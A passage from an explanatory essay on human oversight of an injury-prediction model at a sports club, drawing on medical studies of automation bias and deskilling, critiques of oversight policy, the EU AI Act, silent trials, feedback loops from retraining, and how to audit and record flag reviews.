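People also tend to count the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent when they were not. A physiotherapist would make the same mistake by counting soreness as new evidence when it was already in the model's data.

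The score can also change people's confidence without changing their judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they had changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A physiotherapist who changes "possibly tight" to "definitely tight" after seeing a high score may have no more evidence than before.

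Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American physicians a customised language model to use before or after making their own diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's view first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. Overall scores were similar, at 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

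The likely explanation is that the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians did with its help, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped them. A club can't expect the same benefit from a model that ranks players only a little better than chance. It should have staff examine players before seeing the model's output while the model is weak, and reconsider if it ever gets a model that outperforms them.

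Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's diagnoses could anchor the AI's. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's supposedly independent answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A club could make a similar mistake by entering the physiotherapist's finding into the model's data and then treating the new score as a second opinion.

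### Losing the skill behind the check

A check also depends on skills that staff may practise less once a model does part of the work. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres still performed some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after.

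The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The adjusted odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI, so the two groups may have differed. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't fully explain how patients were selected or report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

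However, the result is more convincing because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. If the doctors had stayed equally good at finding adenomas, the detection rate should have risen slightly.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

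| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval overlaps the Polish one, so chance and the different outcome measures could explain part of the disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear after AI is withdrawn.

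If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because a skill that comes back so easily was probably never lost. The Polish doctors may have become less vigilant because they were used to having the AI mark polyps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), Budzyń and two co-authors reply to letters, describing their work as hypothesis-generating and asking for better trials.

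Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, which does no harm if they can still manage when the tool fails. But an injury model that misses most injuries does not reliably take over any part of the task. A club physiotherapist is closer to the position of the Polish doctors, because the model keeps running while he looks after players it has not flagged.

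### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many laws and policies allow organisations to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's bad outputs, and that research mostly shows they cannot. The policies then do harm, because they give a false sense of security and make a faulty algorithm easier to justify.

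Green argues that before an organisation adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the use is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that evidence. He is writing about government, where people often have no choice about being assessed. A footballer has more power than someone applying for benefits, but he also can't easily refuse to be assessed by his employer's injury model.

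Overseers may not do much better when a system explains itself, although people often propose this as a remedy. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested it with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. A deliberately biased model reduced the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be chance.

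Later results are more encouraging. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps roughly halved the share of the AI's wrong ratings that radiologists followed, though the heatmap session always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians were better at correcting a language model's errors when its output included the reasoning for a diagnosis. People can check that reasoning, but a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model. The list of inputs that injury software typically displays is more like a heatmap.

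The better reply to Green is that oversight can work when the overseer has information the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. Radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, so overseers don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because its badly set threshold caused too many false alarms for good oversight to offset.

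An overseer also needs time to check an alert, authority to disagree with it and feedback on whether their judgment was right. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses had at least the time and the authority, and they could see the patient in person. Deaths fell there, although nobody has shown that the nurses were the reason.

A club can give its physiotherapist fifteen minutes per player and the authority to impose a restriction. Giving him feedback on his decisions is much harder. Only about two of the flagged players he checks in a season would be about to get injured, which is too few to show whether his judgement adds anything. If he restricts a player who then stays fit, he doesn't find out whether the restriction helped.

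Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too general, but he is right to demand evidence. A protocol's requirement that a physiotherapist review every flag should not count in favour of buying a weak model until the club has tested whether those reviews catch errors.

### Elish on who takes the blame

The person who approves an alert may still be held responsible for it, even if their check added nothing. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

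One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, but automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, then returned control to them at the worst moment.

A physiotherapist could easily end up in this position. If he clears every flagged player in the rugby data, eight of the 626 will get injured in their next session, and each time the record will show that he dismissed the model's warning. The record is less likely to include who chose a threshold that produced 618 false flags, or that he had ten minutes to see three players that morning. Reviewers who know the player was injured will also judge his decision more harshly than it deserves.

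Elish relies on case studies of accidents, which can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. Her argument also shouldn't be used to excuse everyone who operates a machine. A physiotherapist who had enough time, access to the player and the necessary authority, but ticked the box without an examination, deserves much of the blame. It seems fair to hold a physiotherapist responsible for the quality of his examination, but not for failing to foresee an injury that nothing in the examination suggested. Whoever bought the model and set the threshold should be named as responsible for those decisions.

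### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
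- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover some of the conditions for useful oversight, but neither sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, so they don't fully meet Green's demand. Awareness is also weak protection. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but many still appear to have followed the planted errors.

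These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in *The National Law Review*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

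A club's injury model may never fall under the EU's rules for high-risk AI. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The EU's definition of a medical device includes the "prediction" and "prevention" of disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. Software that forecasts injuries in healthy players to help plan their training is therefore arguably not a medical device. A regulator could disagree, especially if the vendor also claims that the software detects existing injuries or guides rehabilitation. A hospital model that predicts when patients will deteriorate is much more likely to count as a medical device.

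The model could also be high-risk because players are employees. Annex III of the Act covers AI intended for decisions about the terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. This probably includes a score intended for team selection or contract decisions, but not one that stays with the medical staff and leads to an examination. It is harder to classify a score that a fitness coach uses directly to decide who does which session, since that looks rather like allocating tasks by personal traits. The Act exempts some listed systems that play only a minor part in a decision, but not those that profile individuals, and predicting one employee's health is a form of profiling.

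EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Regulators' guidance says that a token human check does not avoid this restriction. Leaving a player out of one training session is unlikely to have such an effect, but refusing him a new contract because of his score could.

### Which remedies have evidence

A randomised trial gives some support for showing people how uncertain the output is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage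 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers calculated the rating from three other language models, so the physicians got further opinions as well as a warning, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A club with a single injury model couldn't copy the rating, but it could copy the general statement of accuracy by printing "about one in 78 flags like this comes before an injury" next to each flag. This costs nothing, but it only addresses the problem of staff accepting wrong flags. To reduce false reassurance, the display would also need to show that the model misses about 85% of injuries.

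A second reader can catch what the first one missed, but both can make the same mistake. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency brain scans that two radiologists had read. AI found 24 cases of bleeding that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist had caught 16 of them but missed the other eight. Shared mistakes become more likely if the second reader sees the first one's answer or if both see the score. At a club, examining every flagged player twice would double the time needed for checks, nearly all of it for false flags. It makes more sense to have a second clinician examine a small random sample of players, including some without a flag.

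Evidence from outside medicine supports planting test cases, which are a few flags that the club knows to be wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process control system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always enough. The laboratory study was small and doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Planted cases also let the club measure how often staff catch an error, which it can't do from real injuries because they are too rare.

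There is less evidence for regular periods without the model. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend them for keeping up unaided skills, but none of the colonoscopy studies tested whether they work. One reason to try them is that switching off a weak model loses few correct flags. If a province hid the scores from its physiotherapist for one week in four, it would lose about half of one correct flag in nine months. The analyst could keep recording the scores and compare what the physiotherapist finds in weeks when the scores are visible and weeks when they are hidden.

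Examining the player before looking at the score has the weakest experimental support of these remedies, because the radiologists in Pesapane's study often abandoned a correct first rating. It is still worth doing, since the physiotherapist has to examine the player anyway and doing it first adds no time.

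## Testing, recording and auditing the protocol

Few remedies for careless approval have good evidence behind them, so a club has to test for itself whether its protocol works. It should plan the test before the first live flag, because once staff start restricting flagged players, it becomes much harder to learn what happens to such players without restrictions.

### The order of work

A club starting now could take these steps in one season.

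1. Run the model silently for about eight weeks. It scores the squad every day, but only the analyst sees the scores. He counts the flags and notes which data arrive late or not at all.
2. Set the threshold and the staffing together, using the alert budget. The staffing has to cope with the busiest of the eight weeks as well as the average one.
3. Rehearse on about ten past cases, including players who got injured without a flag and flagged players who stayed fit. The analyst hides the outcomes, and staff work through the cases against the clock. One rehearsal should fall on a day when the doctor is away.
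4. Write down what would make the club stop.
5. Go live with one tier, so that every flag leads to the same check.
6. Review the protocol after six weeks, at mid-season and at the end of the season, on dates fixed in advance.

Silent running can expose faults that a test on past data misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that needs surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past data but fell to 0.50 when researchers ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the results, and it classed every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main problem was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Converting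 them raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 on another group of patients. A club could have a similar problem if its GPS supplier changed the units in an export file.

An eight-week silent period with four flags a week gives about 32 flags, enough to measure how much staff time they take. A squad might have only four relevant injuries in that time, too few to measure the model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this stage to look for missing data, delays and patients unlike those the model was trained on, all of which show up quickly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the model's output against the patients'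 actual clinical condition. A club can do some of this checking by comparing the flags with the physiotherapist's own weekly list.

The analyst may see a very high score during the silent period and feel he should warn someone. The club should agree beforehand that he passes on any symptom a player reports but keeps the scores to himself. With a model as imprecise as the rugby one, he would be withholding very little useful information. A hospital would find it harder to defend withholding scores if one alert in five preceded a serious deterioration.

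The stopping conditions need numbers. A club might stop if staff check fewer than 80% of flags on time for four weeks in a row, or if the share of players who complete the questionnaire falls by a third. It might also stop if, after a season, examining flagged players has produced no more findings than examining unflagged ones. The club would then hide the scores again, while staff kept asking the whole squad about symptoms. These figures are guesses, and hospitals offer few examples to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that papers often call for rules on retiring a model but rarely show how an organisation has done it.

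### A sample protocol for a squad of 30

This invented club trains at 10:30.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A morning score above the threshold (about four flags a week), once the analyst has checked the data by 9:00 |
| Checker | The physiotherapist on the day's rota, or the named deputy |
| Time limit | Result to the fitness coach by 10:00 |
| Default action | Confirmed: half of the session and no sprints, for up to three days. Uncertain or unchecked: no running near top speed. Not confirmed: normal training |
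| Window | Confirmed: seven days, with a full examination on day 3. Otherwise: until the morning after the next session |
| Closing rule | Confirmed: the doctor closes it after two normal mornings with a supervised sprint session between them. Otherwise: the physiotherapist closes it after a morning without symptoms |
| Override | Only the doctor may ease a restriction, with a name, time and reason in writing; a player may always ask for an easier session |
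| Record | One entry per flag by the end of the day, including flags that led to no action |

### When success looks like failure

A fall in the model's precision should not be a stopping condition by itself, because a protocol that prevents injuries will lower measured precision. Suppose the model raises 100 flags in a season, and 10 of them would precede an injury if nobody acted. The staff restrict the flagged players and prevent half of those injuries. Five flags now precede an injury, so measured precision falls from 10% to 5%.

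| Effect of the restriction | Injuries after 100 flags | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% |
| Prevents half | 5 | 5% |
| Prevents all | 0 | 0% |
| Raises the risk by a fifth | 12 | 12% |

If the staff judge restrictions by precision, the harmful one in the last row looks best and the perfect one looks worst. They can't settle the question by looking at individual cases either, because when a restricted player stays fit, nobody can tell whether he is one of the five whose injury was prevented or one of the 90 who would have stayed fit anyway.

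*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes the same problem in healthcare. The more effective a model and the response to it are, the faster the model appears to deteriorate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a model can harm people while staying accurate. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. They die even sooner than before, so the model separates shorter-lived from longer-lived patients at least as well as it did. A club might cause similar harm if it kept taking sprints away from high-risk players whose hamstrings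 needed them.

According to a table in the 2023 preprint of that paper, if nobody received the treatment before and high-risk people now do, a lower AUC indicates benefit and a higher one indicates harm. This holds only under strict assumptions, including that the hospital previously treated everyone alike. A club can't take a lower AUC as proof of success, because its physiotherapist was probably already holding some players back, and a broken sensor can also lower the AUC.

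Another of their results is easier to use. If a model is well calibrated both before and after people start to act on it, then either their decisions haven't changed or the changes made no difference to outcomes. If 10% of flagged players got injured during the silent period and 10% still do once restrictions are in place, the restrictions are probably not preventing injuries. The club would need a lot of flags to be sure of either figure.

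In principle, a club can tell a successful protocol from a failing model by counting injuries among unflagged players. Suppose the squad would have 20 injuries in a season without the protocol, ten after a flag and ten without one. If the restrictions work, the club will see five after a flag and ten without, for a total of 15. If the model has deteriorated and the restrictions do nothing, the club might also see five after a flag, but 15 without, for a total of 20. However, a single club can't reliably tell whether a difference between 15 and 20 injuries is due to chance.

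### Retraining on changed outcomes

If precision falls, retraining the model on the club's latest data can make its predictions worse. Those data include players who had worrying scores, trained less and stayed fit. Unless the data also record that they trained less, the model will learn that players like them are safe.

Suppose a certain pattern of workload and past injuries carries a 10% risk of injury, restricting the player halves that risk, and the club flags anyone at 8% or more. The club retrains the model every summer on data from the season just finished.

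| Season | Risk the model predicts | Flagged and restricted? | Players injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Yes | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | No | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 5% |

In season 2, the club withdraws protection from these players because the protection worked. Using several seasons of data would reduce the swings, but the predictions would still be based on a mix of restricted and unrestricted players.

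Retraining can also reinforce a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient therefore gets no machine and dies. When the hospital retrains the model, such patients appear to have even worse prospects.

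HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports a simulation in which a model that predicts hospital deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Two models running at once also made each other less accurate, which matters to a club that uses one model for hamstring injuries and another for illness.

The best remedy is to record both the planned session and the one the player actually did, then build a model that predicts his risk if he trains as planned. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of model for choosing treatments. But it can only estimate how full training affects high-risk players if some of them train fully. Deleting the restricted players from the data doesn't solve the problem, because most of those who remain had a normal examination and were at lower risk anyway.

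A single club probably shouldn't rebuild its model. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that an extensive update can perform worse than a simple one when there are too few events to support it, and a squad has about 20 relevant injuries a season. The club would be safer keeping the original model, preserving the data from the silent period, and leaving rebuilding to a supplier or league with data on many more injuries.

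### Why one club can't measure the effect

A squad of 30 would have roughly 20 non-contact lower-limb injuries in a season at the Irish rugby rate.

Suppose the club compares one season without the protocol to one season with it. If the protocol does nothing, the second season will still have at least five fewer injuries about a quarter of the time, by chance. If the protocol prevents a quarter of all injuries, the second season will still show no improvement more than one time in five.

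A simple formula gives the number of injuries the club would need to see without the protocol, before comparing them with an equally long period with it:

injuries needed = 7.84 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

Here r is the injury rate with the protocol divided by the rate without it. The 7.84 gives the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level.

| Fall in all injuries | What would produce it | Injuries needed | Seasons without the protocol, then as many with it |
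|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The model flags every injury and staff prevent half | 47 | 2.4 |
| 25% | The model flags half and staff prevent half of those | 220 | 11 |
| 7.5% | The model flags 15%, as in Irish rugby, and staff prevent half of those | 2,680 | 134 |

Even these estimates are optimistic, because the formula treats injuries as independent. In the Irish study, two players had nine injuries each and 26 had none, so selling one injury-prone player could change a club's total more than the protocol does. Over 11 seasons, the club will also have changed its coach, pitches and most of its squad.

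### Pooling and randomising

A league of 20 such clubs would have about 400 of these injuries a season. If half of the clubs used the protocol, the other half would have about 200 injuries a season, so the league could detect a 25% fall in little more than a season. It would need about 13 seasons to detect a fall of 7.5%. Both periods would be longer in practice because clubs differ in their injury rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial, in which caregivers are randomly assigned access to the model, the best way to test whether the model is safe.

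Clubs would have to count injuries and respond to flags in the same way. Part of this is feasible, since the Irish provinces already share one type of GPS unit and one system for injury records. Rival clubs may not want to reveal who is struggling, so the league could hold the data and return only the totals.

Randomising individual flags would give a more direct answer. When a player's score is only just above the threshold and the physiotherapist finds nothing, he could be randomly assigned to skip the last sprints or train normally. If such players have a 2% risk and the restriction halves it, the trial would need about 2,300 flags in each group. At two borderline flags per club per week, that would take about three seasons with 20 clubs and nearly 60 with one.

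If a doctor believes that a particular player needs a restriction, that player should not be in the trial, because chance shouldn't decide whether a doctor protects a patient. Random assignment is justifiable for borderline flags with a normal examination, because nobody knows whether cutting sprints prevents injuries or makes later ones more likely. Always or never restricting these players would expose them to the same uncertainty, and nobody would learn from it.

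The case for the trial depends on safeguards. Players are employees and may feel unable to refuse, so an independent ethics committee should approve the trial, and players should be able to decline without the coach finding out. Independent monitors should also watch the results and end the trial early if one group of players is clearly doing worse. The trial would still not show whether restrictions help players with much higher scores.

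If clubs refuse to randomise, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* suggests target trial emulation. Researchers describe the trial they would have run, including who could join and when follow-up would start, then imitate it as closely as possible with existing records. This can prevent some errors, such as starting follow-up at the flag for restricted players but at the next match for others. It can't correct for unrecorded differences between players, such as a limp that the physiotherapist noticed but didn't write down.

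### Auditing the process

One club can still measure whether staff follow the protocol, because flags are much more common than injuries. A club that gets four flags a week will have 160 in 40 weeks. If the share checked on time fell from 95% to 75%, the club would see about ten late checks in ten weeks instead of the expected two. The warning signs below are starting points that no study has tested.

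| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Flags checked on time | Below 90% in any month |
| Override rate for each person | Twice that of a colleague with similar flags |
| Agreement between two blinded checkers | Little better than chance |
| Planted cases handled correctly | Fewer than two-thirds |
| Injuries among unflagged players | Any player who had reported a symptom that nobody followed up |

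To measure agreement, two clinicians examine the same players without knowing the scores or each other's findings. Suppose they see 40 players. Both find something in six players and neither does in 26, so they agree on 32, or 80%. But each reports a finding in ten players, a quarter of the total, so they would agree on 62.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (80 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, whether a player gets restricted depends a good deal on which clinician is on duty. The remedy is probably for the clinicians to agree on what counts as a finding, such as a tight hamstring.

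The analyst can plant a test case by giving a false high score to a player whom another clinician has just examined and found normal. If the physiotherapist then confirms the flag, the score may have influenced the physiotherapist's judgment. Someone other than the analyst can test the data check by replacing two of a player's GPS sessions with zeros in a copy of the records. The doctor has to know about every planted case and cancel it before it changes anyone's training. Staff and players should hear before the season that some flags will be false.

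One planted case a month is enough, since each takes up a real check, but a year's results will be rough. If staff handle nine of 12 correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so only a serious failure will stand out.

To check whether staff have stopped paying attention to unflagged players, which planted flags can't test, the club should list the unflagged players who reported a new symptom and count how many staff examined that day. After every injury to an unflagged player, the doctor should also review what the player reported in the week before.

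An audit shows only whether a club is following its protocol. Staff can check every flag on time, agree perfectly and catch every planted error while the restrictions prevent no injuries. The club still needs evidence from a league or a trial to know whether the protocol is worth following.

### Changes that should trigger a review

Some changes should not wait for the next fixed date.

- New sensors. If possible, players should wear the old and new units together for two weeks. If the new unit records 8% more sprinting, the model may treat the difference as a jump in workload.
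- A new head coach. Different training changes the model's inputs, so the analyst should recount the weekly flags. The coach also needs to agree to the restrictions before he meets one two days before a match.
- A model update. The analyst should run both versions on last season's data and list the players whose flags change. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* warns that updates can alter a model's output unpredictably, and that even a model nobody touches can deteriorate as its setting changes.
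- A different population. A club that extends the model from its senior men to its women's team or academy should begin again with silent running.

A club should review its model every year even if none of this happens. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a study that followed four medical models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. Their performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year.

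After any of these changes, staff can keep examining players, but it makes sense to suspend any restriction based on an uncertain or unchecked flag until the analyst confirms that the scores behave as before.

### What the record must hold

An inquiry into a serious injury may begin two years later, when the analyst and the head coach have both left. The reviewers will need to reconstruct what staff knew on the morning of the injury and what they could have done about it.

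| Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Score, threshold and model version | A newer version may give the same data a different score |
| The model's inputs as they stood that morning | Later corrections could hide an error that staff faced at the time |
| Who received the flag, when, and how many others he had | It shows whether he had time for a proper check |
| The first finding, with any later change and its reason | It shows whether the score may have changed his mind |
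| The planned session, the restriction and the session the player did | It shows whether anyone ignored the restriction |
| What staff told the player and what he wanted | It shows whether he had a say in the risk |
| Each override, with a name, time and reason | It shows who took responsibility |
| What happened to the player afterwards | Reviewers need it to judge the protocol, though not the individual decision |

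Staff should be able to add to an entry but not overwrite it, and the system should log everyone who opens it, because the entries are health records. The club should also keep a dated note of who chose the model and the threshold, along with each review and its result.

The outcome belongs in a separate field that the system can hide. Reviewers can then read the case up to 10:00 on the morning of the flag and write down whether the staff's decision was reasonable before they learn if the player got hurt. Including a few cases where the player stayed fit would make the outcome harder to guess.
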